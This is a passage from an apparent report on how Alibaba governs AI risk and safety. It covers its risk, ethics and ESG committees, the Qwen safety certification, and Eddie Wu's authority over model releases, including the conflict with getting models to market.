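At group level, responsibility for risk passed from an executive post to a committee. Shao, the former chief risk officer, was chairing the Group Risk Management Committee by 2024. National Business Daily's *阿里合伙人迭代* (2026) reported in June that he had since left the Partnership. Age is a likely reason, since he was 59 in the previous year's report and Alibaba until recently required most partners to retire at 60. It is unclear whether he still chairs the committee, which he could do without being a partner. The company's executive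 officers still do not include a chief risk officer.

The technology ethics committee was still active in September 2025, when a University of Hong Kong biography named Fu Hongyu as its head researcher (HKU, 2025). Fu also directs the AI Governance Center at AliResearch, Alibaba's research institute, and has written reports on AI security and governance. Fu's work is policy research, and nothing in the biography suggests that Fu decides when Alibaba releases a model.

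Alibaba's board has a committee for environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. According to the company's fiscal 2025 ESG report, the committee assesses ESG risks and supervises the company's response, while a group of senior managers sets the goals and reports to the committee. AI safety is presumably part of the committee's job, since Alibaba covers it on its ESG pages. One of these pages, *Business integrity*, covers AI safety alongside staff ethics exams and integrity agreements with suppliers. Alibaba says there that its Qwen models were among the first to receive "enhanced-level" safety compliance certification under a Chinese national scheme.

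Eddie Wu has the most direct control over the models. In April 2026 Alibaba created a group technology committee headed by Eddie Wu, and assigned Wu Zeming to build the platform that runs AI models for the company's businesses. In June it merged its Tongyi model division with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which reports directly to Eddie Wu. If a safety test gave Alibaba reason to delay a model, the decision would therefore probably reach Eddie Wu, who is also responsible for getting the model to market. Zheng had wanted to keep the anti-counterfeiting work free of that kind of conflict.
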